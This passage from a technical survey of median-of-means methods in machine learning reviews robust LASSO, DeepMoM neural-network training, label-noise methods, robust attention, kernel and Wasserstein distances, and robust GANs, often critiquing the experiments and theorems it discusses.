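A single outlier raised the error of the ordinary LASSO from nearly 0 to about 550. A coefficient of 20 on every feature fits that outlier perfectly, since 500 × 20 = 10,000, and this solution is already about 450 away from the true coefficients. MOM-LASSO still gave useful estimates. But the outliers were extreme and all alike, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler errors.

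In the classification study, Lecué and colleagues began with 600 points in two overlapping clouds, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), one for each label. They added 30 outliers around (24, 8) and gave them the label of the cloud at (−1, −1). The outliers ruined the results of the ordinary perceptron (a simple linear classifier) and logistic regression, while the MoM versions with 120 blocks still separated the clouds well. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because 120 is four times the number of outliers, which makes Δ equal to 0, and the probability bound then gives no guarantee.

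They also tested the classifiers on real data from a search for pulsars, which are rotating neutron stars. The task was to distinguish pulsars from noise in 17,898 radio signals. Each run used four-fifths of the signals for training and the rest for testing. The MoM classifiers were about as accurate as the best standard methods. Because no outliers were added, the result shows that using a robust method sacrificed little accuracy, but it doesn't show any benefit. Accuracy is also a crude measure for this task, because most of the signals are noise and a classifier that never found a pulsar would still score well.

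### Choosing the number of blocks and other settings

The best number of blocks, K, depends on the purpose. On the pulsar data, 10 blocks gave the best classification, but the outlier score flagged a significant number of points only with around 1,000 blocks of about 18 signals each, because even a mild outlier can noticeably change the average of a small block. For prediction, Lecué and colleagues recommend the smallest safe K, about twice the number of outliers.

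That number is usually unknown. The standard way to choose settings is *cross-validation*, which trains the model on part of the data, measures its average loss on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. An outlier in the test data can ruin that average. Lecué and Lerasle therefore use the median-of-means of the test loss in each split, then take the median over splits. In their LASSO experiment, this method chose more blocks as they added outliers. With few outliers and light-tailed data, it chose one block, which is ordinary LASSO, or close to one.

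Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018), in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*, went further and treated the choice of training data as another setting. Their method trains an ordinary, non-robust algorithm on many small subsets of the data, with several settings for each subset. If there are enough subsets, at least one contains no outliers. The method then has to find a good candidate, which it does with the min-max rule:

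m̂ = argmin_m max_m′ MoM(ℓ_m − ℓ_m′),

where the median runs over V test blocks that neither candidate used for training. With a finite list of candidates, a computer can solve this problem exactly. There is no gap between the estimator in the theorem and the one that the program computes.

If there are M candidates and V is at least three times the number of outliers, the chosen candidate is nearly as good as the best one, up to an extra loss of order σ²V/n, with probability at least 1 − M²e^(−V/48). One experiment tested the method on 1,000 points with 2,000 features, of which 20 mattered. Half of the outliers were extreme, as in the earlier LASSO experiment, and the other half only had heavy-tailed noise. Training the LASSO on 24 subsets with 7 values of λ gave 168 candidates, and the experiment used 40 test blocks.

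With up to 48 outliers, the method did as well as the best candidate and chose a subset with no extreme outliers. The theorem's condition on V allows at most 13 outliers, and even then its probability bound guarantees nothing with 168 candidates and 40 test blocks. A 99% guarantee would require more than 700 test blocks, but the theorem allows at most 125 for a sample of this size. The method's practical drawback is that the final model learns from at most an eighth of the data, which is wasteful if the data are clean.

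## How is a neural network trained with it, and does it help?

The median-block method needs only a loss and its gradient, so in principle it can train anything that gradient descent can, including a neural network. Huang and Lederer (2021) applied the min-max version to networks in *DeepMoM*. Their method is meant to handle everyday flaws in data, such as measurement errors and unreliable sources, rather than attacks designed to fool a particular network.

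In these networks, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to each sum. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). The loss is the squared error when the network predicts a number and the *cross-entropy* when it chooses between classes. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a single confident mistake can have an arbitrarily large loss.

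### The DeepMoM algorithm

DeepMoM follows the min-max algorithm of Lecué and Lerasle, using two copies of the same network as the models f and g. The copies have different weights, because otherwise every loss difference would be zero and the median could not single out a block. Each round draws a random batch of 0.15n data points and divides only that batch into K blocks. The first network takes a gradient step to lower its loss on the median block. The median block is then found again among the same K blocks using the updated first network, and the second network takes a gradient step to lower its own loss on it.

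Training stops after 20,000 rounds, or earlier if a step moves one network's weights by a distance of 0.01 or less. The first network is the result, and the second affects it only by helping to determine which block is the median.

In the ten-point example with five fixed blocks, the two slopes start at 1.9 and 2.2, and the step size is 0.01. Block 4 is the median block for both updates. The updates raise the first slope to 1.94 and lower the second to 2.18, so both move towards 2.10, the min-max estimate.

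The preprint has a minus sign in the second update where the method needs a plus. The second network should maximize the loss difference, so its update must add the gradient of that difference. Subtracting the gradient raises the second network's own loss. In the example, the second slope would go from 2.2 to 2.22 and keep moving away from the data. The minus sign looks like a misprint, because the text correctly describes the update as an ascent. Readers can check the sign in the R code that Huang and Lederer published.

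With one block, DeepMoM reduces to ordinary training. The median of a single number is that number, so the objective is the first network's average loss minus the second's. The best choice of the second network then doesn't depend on the first, so the first network just minimises its average loss. In the algorithm, its update becomes an ordinary gradient step on the whole batch.

### What Huang and Lederer prove

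Huang and Lederer state that the algorithm converges if some choice of weights makes the objective zero. Read literally, this condition always holds, because two identical networks have a loss difference of zero on every block. Huang and Lederer describe the condition as assuming a perfect fit, but a network that fits every training example perfectly also fits the wrong ones, which a robust method should prevent.

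Their proof consists of a reference to two earlier works on optimisation. It omits the main difficulty, which is that one network is trained to lower the objective and the other to raise it. Alternating updates of this kind can fail to converge. For example, if x is updated to lower the function xy and y to raise it, small steps of fixed size circle the solution at (0, 0) forever.

They prove no bound on the error of the trained network either. The theorem for the min-max estimator doesn't provide one, because it assumes a convex class of models. Networks of a fixed size aren't a convex class, since the average of two networks is generally a larger network. In *Distribution Estimation of Contaminated Data via DNN-based MoM-GANs*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2022) later proved an error bound for deep ReLU networks trained with median-of-means, but for generative models rather than regression or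 classification.

Huang and Lederer say they are less interested in the mathematics of the algorithm than in showing that the approach works, so the case for DeepMoM depends on its experiments.

### Simulated regression

In the regression tests, a network with random weights generated the data, and other networks were trained to recover that network. The three setups had 1,000 to 2,000 data points, 50 inputs, and five to ten hidden layers of 20 to 50 units. Half of each data set was used for training and half for testing.

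The table shows the setup with 1,000 points and five layers of 50 units. Each number is an average squared error over 20 data sets, divided by DeepMoM's error on "clean" data, which still includes normal noise.

| Training data | DeepMoM | Absolute loss | Huber loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 5% of outputs corrupted | 1.22 | 12.09 | 7.36 | 17.42 |
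| 15% of outputs corrupted | 1.48 | 26.81 | 33.69 | 72.21 |
| 25% of outputs corrupted | 2.47 | 80.34 | 68.76 | 121.58 |
| Student-t noise, one degree of freedom | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| 25% of inputs corrupted | 1.37 | 1.66 | 1.90 | 1.75 |

When 25% of the outputs are corrupted, a network trained with the squared loss has 49 times the error of one trained with DeepMoM. The outliers in this test are extreme, since each adds three to five times the largest true output, always in the same direction.

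However, the DeepMoM column depends on a selection step that no one could carry out in practice. Huang and Lederer trained with 1, 21, 41, 61, 81, 101 and 121 blocks, then kept the result with the lowest test error, measured against the true network, which a user doesn't have. Since one block gives ordinary training, the best of these seven results can hardly be worse than the result for the squared loss. Huber loss had a similar advantage because they kept the best of six thresholds, but they made only one attempt each with the absolute and squared losses.

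The clean data show that something other than robustness is helping DeepMoM. The noise there is normally distributed, so a median should offer no advantage over an average, yet the squared loss has 1.6, 3.6 and 2.1 times DeepMoM's error in the three setups. Training a network involves random choices, so the best of seven runs tends to beat a single run even if all seven use the same method. The small blocks may also help, because noisier updates can reduce overfitting. A fairer test would give the squared loss seven runs too, and choose among them without using the true network.

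In all nine tests with corrupted inputs, the squared loss had between 1.3 and 2.0 times DeepMoM's error, but the ratio was always larger on clean data in the same setup. These tests therefore provide no evidence that DeepMoM's advantage comes from handling bad inputs better. This is disappointing, because protection against bad inputs is one of the main theoretical advantages of median-of-means over robust losses.

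The results for heavy-tailed noise are similar. The squared loss's disadvantage was about the same as on clean data, or smaller, even with Student-t noise with one degree of freedom, which has no mean and should make the squared loss do badly. The noise was probably too small to matter. Its typical size is 1, while the true network's outputs are between about 100 and 300, according to a rough calculation from the distribution of the weights. In the setup with 1,600 points, Huber loss had a lower error than DeepMoM on this test (1.81 against 1.99), although the table's caption ranks DeepMoM first in every setting.

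That leaves the corrupted outputs, where the gap is far too large for the choice of the best run to explain.

### How many points are in a block?

With n = 1,000, a batch of 0.15n has 150 points, or 75 if n counts only the training half. Huang and Lederer round the block size down and put the remaining points in the last block. Splitting 150 points into 121 blocks this way gives 120 blocks of one point and one block of 30. A batch of 75 points is too small to put a point in each of the 121 blocks.

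At this end of the range, DeepMoM is close to taking the plain median of the individual loss differences, and it usually updates each network using a single example. With 25% outliers, blocks must be this small for most of them to be free of outliers. A block of two points contains no outliers with probability 56%, but a block of three does so with probability 42%. With batches of 150, only the four largest block counts leave most blocks free of outliers. With 21 blocks of about seven points each, only about 13% are.

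As with the linear models, finding the median block takes a lot of computation. Each update requires the losses of both networks on all 150 points, but usually uses the gradients from only one or two of those points.

### Spirals and cancer types

The first classification test uses 1,000 points in the plane, arranged in five interlocking spirals, one for each class. The network has two layers of 150 units, and half of the points are for training. Huang and Lederer changed some of the labels to other classes and compared DeepMoM with ordinary cross-entropy training:

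| Wrong labels | DeepMoM | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 15% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| 25% | 85.6% | 73.2% |

In another test, corrupted inputs made a difference only when 25% of the points were affected (93.8% against 90.2%). DeepMoM again had the advantage of using the best of several block counts, this time 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests they come from a single test set of 500 points. A gap of 12 percentage points is too large to be due to the choice of test points, but another training run could give a different gap.

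The usual argument about clean blocks can't explain this improvement. Even with 11 blocks, each block has at least six points, and with 25% wrong labels at most 18% of the blocks are free of errors. Training on the median block may still help because it avoids the blocks with the most errors. Or the improvement may come from updating on a few points at a time, which can make it harder for a network to memorise wrong labels. Ordinary training on equally small batches would distinguish between the two explanations, but Huang and Lederer did not report such a test.

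The second test uses real data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples. The task is to tell seven types of cancer apart from 1,881 measurements of microRNA, short molecules that help to regulate genes. There are 2,597 samples, and Huang and Lederer measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepMoM | 91.49% |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | 84.37% |
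| Logistic regression, absolute-value penalty | 78.78% |
| Network with cross-entropy | 78.12% |

This is the most interesting result, because nobody added outliers and choosing the number of blocks did not require knowing the truth. Huang and Lederer attribute the gain to heavy tails in parts of the data, citing earlier work on gene expression. However, the ordinary network did worse than both versions of logistic regression, a much simpler linear method, so it may have been badly trained. They tried 300 penalty strengths for each logistic regression and several block counts for DeepMoM, but report no comparable tuning of the ordinary network, such as penalizing its weights or stopping training earlier. They also used the whole data set to choose the number of blocks, which may make DeepMoM's score slightly too high.

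### Robust loss functions

A simpler way to protect a network is to change the loss and keep the average. With squared loss, the gradient from an example grows in proportion to its error, so an error of 1,000 has a thousand times the pull of an error of 1. With absolute loss, every error has the same pull. Huber loss behaves like squared loss up to a threshold k and like absolute loss beyond it:

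- u²/2 for an error u of size at most k,
- k(|u| − k/2) for a larger error.

The Cauchy loss grows only logarithmically with the error. Tukey's biweight loss stops growing beyond some point, so errors larger than that contribute nothing to the gradient. Using either one requires changing only one line of a training program.

More has also been proved about them. A loss is *Lipschitz-continuous* if it changes by at most a constant times the change in the prediction, which is true of all four but not of squared loss. In *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, Lederer (2020) proved bounds on the expected loss of deep networks trained with such losses, under minimal assumptions on the data. Xie and colleagues mention a later bound by Xu and others for deep regression with a logarithmically truncated loss. This bound holds even if the data have infinite variance.

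On clean data, the absolute and Huber losses both had lower errors than squared loss in all three of Huang and Lederer's setups, so their results don't support their objection that robust losses use good data less efficiently than squared loss. Median-of-means has no obvious advantage in efficiency either, since with many blocks it is no more efficient than the plain median on normal data. The better argument for median-of-means is that training with absolute loss estimates the median of the output for a given input, which is the wrong target if the noise is skewed and the user wants the mean.

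The robust losses did very badly with corrupted outputs, in Huber loss's case partly because of the choice of thresholds. Huang and Lederer took them from the 75th to the 100th percentile of the sizes of the outputs. When 25% of the outputs are huge outliers, even the lowest of these thresholds is about as large as the largest genuine output. With a threshold that high, Huber loss treats almost every genuine error as squared loss would, and the outliers still have a strong pull on the fit. A more usual choice would be a small multiple of the noise level.

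That can't be the whole answer, because absolute loss has no threshold and its error was 80 times DeepMoM's error on clean data. In theory, absolute loss should work well with 25% outliers that all lie above the genuine data, because they move the median only to the 67th percentile of the genuine outputs, which is 0.43 standard deviations too high for normal noise. But this assumes that the network cannot fit individual outliers. The network in the table has about 12,800 parameters and only 500 training points, so it can probably fit all of them. Absolute and Huber loss limit an outlier's pull but never remove it, so a large network can still fit the outlier over thousands of steps, whereas a median block can exclude it altogether.

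This is a plausible reason to prefer DeepMoM for large networks, but Tukey's loss also ignores large errors, and stopping training early can prevent a network from fitting outliers. Huang and Lederer's experiments include neither method.

### Wrong labels and small losses

In classification, the usual problem is wrong labels, and a common remedy is *small-loss selection*, which trains on the examples with the lowest loss. Networks tend to learn the correct labels first, so a high loss early in training may mean the label is wrong. Co-teaching, a well-known method of this kind, trains two networks. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them.

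Small-loss selection is like a trimmed mean that drops only the largest values. It selects examples individually, so it discards less data than DeepMoM. If it drops the 25% of a batch of 150 with the highest losses, it trains on about 112 examples. If DeepMoM splits the same batch into 61 blocks, the median block usually has only two. The disadvantage of small-loss selection is its bias towards easy examples.

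*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared many such methods on medical images, using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Co-teaching and a method called DISC had the highest accuracy overall, but two regularisation methods did best on real-world label errors. A new method for noisy labels therefore has to outperform more than plain cross-entropy, the only method DeepMoM was compared with on the spirals.

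Plain cross-entropy can be a strong baseline when there is plenty of data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports over 90% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so among 101 images of a digit, about 11 have the correct label and about 10 have each of the wrong ones. The correct label is still the most common, and a large data set lets the network learn it. The spirals have only 100 training points per class, which makes wrong labels much easier to memorise. Systematic errors, such as always confusing the same two classes, would be harder to average out.

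The method in *Regroup Median Loss for Combating Label Noise* (2023) is closer to median-of-means. It estimates the loss of a doubtful example from the losses of several selected examples. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the median of regrouped losses gave better results than the mean of the selected losses. This comparison isolates the effect of the median better than the DeepMoM experiments do. Using more examples per median slowed training.

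### Convolutional networks and transformers

Huang and Lederer see no obstacle to using DeepMoM with convolutional networks, which are standard for images, but leave this to future work. In the nearest large test, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) takes a median of gradients instead of choosing a median block by its loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They computed the average gradient on each of three groups of 256 images and updated every weight with the median of its three values. For comparison, they trained the same network with the average of the three values.

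When half of the training images were replaced with random noise, a network trained with the average learned everything, including the noise, and reached 100% training accuracy. A network trained with the median learned the real images well but not the noise, and its training accuracy stayed just below 50%. When all the images were noise, the network trained with the median learned nothing. On the original data, using the median slowed training only slightly.

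Chatterjee and Zielinski emphasise the gap between training and test accuracy, which in the half-noise experiment fell from 77 percentage points with the average to 26 with the median. But subtracting these gaps from the training accuracies gives a test accuracy of about 23% for the average and at most about 24% for the median. Avoiding memorisation of the noise images therefore brought almost no gain on new photographs. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) also describes the success of this line of work as a dramatic reduction of the gap. A smaller gap is useful evidence about memorisation, but it does not show that the network predicts better.

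*Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses the median inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and leaves the training loss unchanged. At each position in a text, a step called *attention* takes a weighted average of information from other words, with more weight on the relevant ones. The median-of-means version draws several random subsets of the words, computes the average weight in each, and uses only the subset whose average is the median.

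They tested small language models on Wikipedia articles, both intact and with selected keywords replaced by the string "AAA". The table gives the perplexity on test data, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better:

| Attention | Intact text | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.29 | 74.56 |
| Median-of-means | 34.68 | 52.14 |
| Down-weighting of unusual words | 32.18 | 54.97 |

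The last row shows the best of Han and colleagues' other robust methods. It was nearly as good as the median on the damaged text and clearly better on the intact text, though it takes more computation. In image classification, the median version lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and gained between one and three points under three kinds of attack. On five time-series tasks, the median version did better than the standard transformer on two and worse on three.

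It is also unclear why these gains occur. The subsets overlap, and in the language experiments each is 80% as long as the text. On average, a single replaced word appears in more than half of them, so we can't explain the gains by arguing that most subsets are clean. Han and colleagues chose overlapping subsets because small separate blocks would give the network too little context.

### Rare but valid examples

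Choosing the median block doesn't separate wrong labels from correct labels on unusual examples. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare form of a disease that the network hasn't yet learned to recognise. Their losses are high, and a small disagreement between the two networks about them can produce a large loss difference, so blocks containing these patients tend to be at the extremes.

With 10 patients per block, about 90% of the blocks contain no one with the rare form. The median block is usually one of these, so the network learns very little about the rare form, however long it trains. With 200 patients per block, about 87% of the blocks contain at least one patient with the rare form, so the network almost certainly learns from these patients.

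The change comes at about 69 patients per block, where half of the blocks contain someone from the rare group. At that size, wrong labels on 1% of the data would also spoil half of the blocks. Blocks small enough to keep out errors in 1% of the data therefore also keep out a valid group that makes up 1% of the data. Reshuffling doesn't solve this, because rare patients tend to push whichever small block they land in towards the extremes.

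Chatterjee and Zielinski give a small example of the same effect with gradients. Four training examples share one informative feature, and each also has a feature of its own. With the average gradient, a linear model learns weights for all five features. With the median gradient, it learns only the shared one, because each of the other features has a gradient of zero on three of the four examples. That is the right result if the individual features are noise, but if one of them is the only sign of a rare disease, the model never learns to use it.

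Ignoring such examples can also reduce accuracy more generally. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) finds that difficult examples in real data contain more information than easy ones, and that memorising them may improve predictions on new data. A method that uses only losses has trouble separating these examples from randomly labelled ones, which the study treats as extremely difficult.

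Overall accuracy can hide the damage, since a classifier that fails on a 1% group can still be 99% accurate. In the cancer data, the rarest type makes up 7% of the samples, but Huang and Lederer report no accuracy for individual types. Anyone using a median block on data with small, important groups should check accuracy for each group separately. The outlier score of Lecué and Lerasle can help if someone who knows the data reviews the low-scoring examples instead of deleting them automatically. The reviewer can then correct the errors and give the rare cases more weight, or train on them separately.

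## How is it used to compare distributions and train generative models?

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, such as pictures of handwritten digits. To train one, we need a measure of the distance between two distributions, that of the data and that of the model's output. Many such measures are the largest difference between two means:

d(P, Q) = max_f |E f(X) − E f(Y)|,

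where X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and f ranges over a class of *test functions*. The usual estimate replaces both means with averages, and a robust estimate uses the median-of-means for one or both. Which f gives the largest difference depends on the data, so the guarantee has to cover the whole class at once, as it does in learning.

### Kernel distances and MONK

A *kernel* k(x, y) measures how similar two items are. The items can be numbers, images or strings of DNA. Behind every kernel is a map φ that turns an item into a vector of features, possibly an infinitely long one, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The *kernel mean embedding* of P is the mean feature vector E φ(X), and the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between two embeddings:

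MMD(P, Q) = ‖E φ(X) − E φ(Y)‖.

This is also the largest difference of means over the test functions f(x) = ⟨v, φ(x)⟩ with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

For real numbers x and y, the quadratic kernel (1 + xy)² has the features 1, √2x and x², so its MMD compares the first two moments. In *MONK*, Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues (2018) tested a quadratic kernel on samples from two normal distributions whose means and standard deviations lay between 0 and 1. They set five values in one sample to 2,000 and five in the other to 4,000. The true MMD is below 2.5, but with 2,000 points per sample, the outliers raise the average of x² by 10,000 in one sample and 40,000 in the other, so the plain estimate is about 30,000.

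The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) doesn't have this problem. All its feature vectors have length 1, so replacing one of n points moves their average by at most √2/n. The median is useful for kernels with unbounded features, such as polynomial kernels and many kernels for strings and graphs.

The MONK estimate of the MMD splits both samples into K blocks, pairs the blocks up, and computes

max_f median_j (average of f(x) in block j − average of f(y) in block j).

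Suppose that s of the n pairs of data points contain an outlier, and let D = 1/2 − s/K. With K = 72 log(1/δ)/D² blocks, the error is at most

(12/D) × max(√((λ_P + λ_Q) log(1/δ)/(Dn)), 2√((T_P + T_Q)/n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ_P and T_P are the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the features' covariance matrix under P, and similarly for Q. As in the tournament for vectors, log(1/δ) multiplies only the eigenvalues, and the bound holds even with infinitely many features.

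K must stay below n/2, so the theorem covers outliers in up to a quarter of the pairs. If the outliers affect a fixed fraction ε of the pairs, K has to grow with n and the bound never falls below about 5.7√(ε(λ_P + λ_Q)), so Lerasle and colleagues can't be right to call the estimates consistent in that case. The constants are also large. On clean data, 99% confidence requires 1,327 blocks and more than 2,650 points per sample, more than any of their experiments used.

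The median-block algorithm with reshuffling computes the estimate. In each round, it replaces f with the function with the largest difference on the current median block. This function's vector v is the difference between the block's two average feature vectors, scaled to length 1. The algorithm takes on the order of n³ + Tn² steps for T rounds, compared with n² for the plain estimate. A faster version compares only points in the same block and takes about n³/K² + Tn²/K steps.

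On clean normal data, MONK was about as accurate as the plain estimate. With the ten outliers and the quadratic kernel, it stayed accurate for a suitable K. It also did better than the plain estimate on clean Pareto data with shape 3, which the theorem doesn't cover because x² then has infinite variance. With the Gaussian kernel, MONK improved little on the plain estimate.

The last experiment used real DNA sequences from two kinds of gene boundary, 766 of each. Both MONK and the plain estimate could distinguish the two kinds. The data had no added outliers, so MONK's main benefit was speed. With 15 blocks, the fast version of MONK took 32 seconds and the plain estimate took 88.

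### The Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, if moving probability costs its amount times the distance moved. Formally, it is the smallest possible value of E‖X − Y‖ over all ways of pairing X from P with Y from Q. It also has a *dual form*,

W(P, Q) = max_φ [E φ(X) − E φ(Y)],

where φ now stands for any test function that changes by at most the distance between its inputs (a *1-Lipschitz* function).

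For numbers, φ(x) = x is such a function, so W is at least as large as the difference between the two means. A single outlier can therefore make W arbitrarily large. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) demonstrates this with 1,000 normally distributed values. As one value moves outwards, the distance between the altered sample and the original grows without limit. The paper caps the cost of moving a point, so that one point can change the distance by only a limited amount.

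Staerman, Laforgue and colleagues (2020), in *When OT meets MoM*, put the median into the dual form instead. They define three estimators, which would be identical if they used averages. The last column gives the share of outliers below which each one is consistent, if both samples have the same share and the number of outliers grows more slowly than n:

| Estimator | How it uses the median | Limit on outliers |
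|---|---|---|
| Separate | Takes the median over blocks in each sample, then subtracts | 50% |
| All pairs | Takes the median difference over every pair of blocks, one from each sample | 29% |
| Matched pairs | Takes the median difference over K fixed pairs, as MONK does | 25% |

Staerman and colleagues also prove that the error of the separate and matched estimators is at most of order n^(−1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, if the clean data lie in a bounded region and the number of outliers grows no faster than n^(d/(d+2)). As in the uniform bounds for learning, the proof uses a net, a finite set of functions that approximates every test function to within ζ. The net needs about exp(ζ^(−d)) members, so a union bound gives an error of order ζ + √(ζ^(−d)/n), and the two terms balance at ζ = n^(−1/(d+2)). Staerman and colleagues stress that "there is no median-of-means miracle", and the bound doesn't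 shrink as n grows if the fraction of outliers is fixed.

The plain estimate on clean data has the rate n^(−1/d), so using the median slows convergence only modestly, but both rates are very slow. In 10 dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data with the median and 1,024 times as much without it, and even a small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

Searching all Lipschitz functions is infeasible, so in practice φ is a neural network, called the *critic*. Clipping its weights to a small range limits how fast its output can change. In a test with 500 points in the plane, 50 of them outliers, 70 blocks were enough to cancel the outliers' effect, although the worst case requires more than 100. Fewer blocks can be enough because some outliers share a block, which leaves about half of 70 random blocks without outliers.

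### The median block in a GAN

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a *generator*, which turns random numbers into artificial examples, and a *discriminator*, which scores examples to separate real from artificial ones. The two networks take turns training: the discriminator learns to widen the gap between the scores of real and artificial examples, and the generator learns to close it.

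In a Wasserstein GAN the discriminator is the critic, and the gap between the average scores approximates the Wasserstein distance, up to an unknown factor. Staerman and colleagues change only the average over the real data:

min_g max_φ [MoM of φ over real examples − average of φ over generated examples].

Training then goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of real examples and generate a batch of artificial ones.
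2. Split the real batch into K blocks and find the one with the median average score.
3. Take a gradient step that raises the critic's scores on that block and lowers them on the artificial examples, then clip the weights.
4. After several such steps, update the generator in the usual way.

They don't split the artificial examples, because it is unclear what would count as an outlier there, and so how many blocks to use.

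### Results on contaminated images

The standard score for generated images is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). It compares the means and covariances of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. Lower scores are better. The table shows scores for an ordinary Wasserstein GAN and for the median version. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

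| Study | Training images | Outliers | Share | Ordinary | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staerman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 1.5% | 57 | 55.9 |
| Staerman and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, five classes | Sandals | 1.5% | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | MNIST | Normal noise | About 1% | 76.5 | 18.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | MNIST | Normal noise | About 2% | 79.7 | 20.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | MNIST | Pareto noise | About 2% | 45.9 | 20.2 |
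| Xie and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten 3s | About 2% | 25.6 | 21.5 |

(The shares for Xie and colleagues are half of the 2% and 4% they quote, because they polluted only about half of the batches.)

The gains in the first two rows are too small to mean much without repeated training runs, but the gains on MNIST are large. It is unclear why a similar share of noise worsened an ordinary GAN's score by about one point in one study and nearly 60 in the other, since the images, the noise and the networks all differ. Xie and colleagues also compared FID scores for several values of K and recommend the range that did best, which gives the median version a small advantage.

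The MNIST experiment used four blocks of 16 images. At the higher noise level, a polluted batch has two or three noise images, which can easily spoil half of the blocks, yet the method still worked. It also worked in a separate test with 10% noise images in which half of the blocks were polluted, scoring 25.1 against 93.4. This is probably because, with an even number of blocks, the method takes the lower of the two middle values as the median. The critic is trained to give high scores to training images that the generator can't yet produce, including the noise images. Two spoiled blocks would therefore rank highest, so the median would come from the second-lowest block, which is clean.

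Although their abstract mentions "other competitive methods", the only rival in their tables is the ordinary Wasserstein GAN. Other robust GANs have coped with more contamination:

- *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) modifies the training objective to allow for a chosen share of outliers. With digits making up 20% of a set of face photographs, a large image generator, StyleGAN 2, still learned to produce mostly faces.
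- Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, train an extra network that gives each real image a weight. On CIFAR-10, the FID stayed roughly level as they added outliers, while that of an ordinary Wasserstein GAN rose.
- *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (2022) uses a classifier to detect outliers. With up to 15% noise images in CIFAR-10, the resulting GAN generated no noisy images, while an ordinary one and a rival robust one both generated several.

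### The theory for deep networks

Xie and colleagues prove an error bound for a GAN in which both networks are deep ReLU networks with bounded weights. The clean images must be independent draws with pixel values between 0 and 1, and more than half of the blocks must be free of outliers, which can take any values. The generator must also be very large, at least 5,489 units wide for 784-pixel MNIST images, and its required size grows with n.

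The bound applies to the distance d(P, Q) with test functions of smoothness b, where b = 1 corresponds to the Wasserstein distance for test functions between −1 and 1. If the number of blocks and the depth of the discriminator stay fixed, the error is of order

n^(−b/p) + n^(−1/2),

where p is the number of pixels. With b = 1 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the first term is 0.986, so all that data has reduced it by only 1.4% from its value for a single image.

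The formula treats K as fixed, so it doesn't show the effect of outliers. K must be more than twice the number of outliers to guarantee that most blocks contain none, and the full bound includes a term of order K/√n. The bound therefore shrinks only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than √n. With 600 outliers among 60,000 images, K/√n is at least 4.9 before constants, while the distance cannot exceed 2. Staerman and colleagues allow far more outliers in high dimensions, but their result is about estimating a distance, not training a generator.

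The theorem doesn't explain the experiments either. It assumes an estimator that splits the whole data set into K blocks and solves the min-max problem exactly, while the experiments split each small batch separately and train the networks step by step. With K = 4, that estimator could withstand only one outlier in the whole data set, and the probability bound gives no guarantee. Even on clean data, the bound requires at least 183 blocks for 99% confidence.

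### Outliers or rare modes?

A *mode* is a cluster of similar examples in a distribution, such as one type of clothing. In their Fashion-MNIST test, Staerman and colleagues treated sandals as outliers because they wanted the model to learn only the other five classes. A shop that sells a few sandals could have the same data but want the model to generate sandals too.

As with genuine extreme values, no method can tell these two cases apart from the data alone. It also needs other information, such as labels, a trusted clean sample, or an assumption about what outliers look like. Balaji and colleagues assume that outliers are much farther from the generated distribution than clean data are. This assumption suits random noise, but a rare mode can also be far from the rest of the data. Their method gives low weights to images that are hard to generate, so it could suppress such a mode too.

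The median can drop a rare mode for the same reason that a network trained on median blocks learns little about a rare disease. If the generator doesn't yet produce sandals, an ordinary critic learns to give them high scores, which rewards the generator for producing something similar. With the median, if most blocks have no sandals, the critic gets little training on them, so the generator is rewarded little for producing them.

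With 16 images per block, this threatens any mode that makes up less than 4.2% of the data. With eight, the threshold rises to 8.3%. Each MNIST digit makes up about 10%, so the experiments above would not have revealed the problem. A better test would reduce one digit to 2% of the data and count how often the trained generator produces it.

### Diffusion models

Most of this work concerns GANs, but *diffusion models* have since become a leading method for generating images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images during training. It can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Its training loss is an average squared error, so outliers can distort it, as they can any average.

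A search of the preprint server arXiv for diffusion models trained with the median-of-means finds none. The nearest relative is a method from Schwank, McCormack and Drton (2025), in *Robust Score Matching*. *Score matching* fits a model by comparing gradients of the log-density, a technique that also underlies diffusion models. For the simpler statistical models in that paper, known as exponential families, the loss is

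½ θᵀΓθ − gᵀθ,

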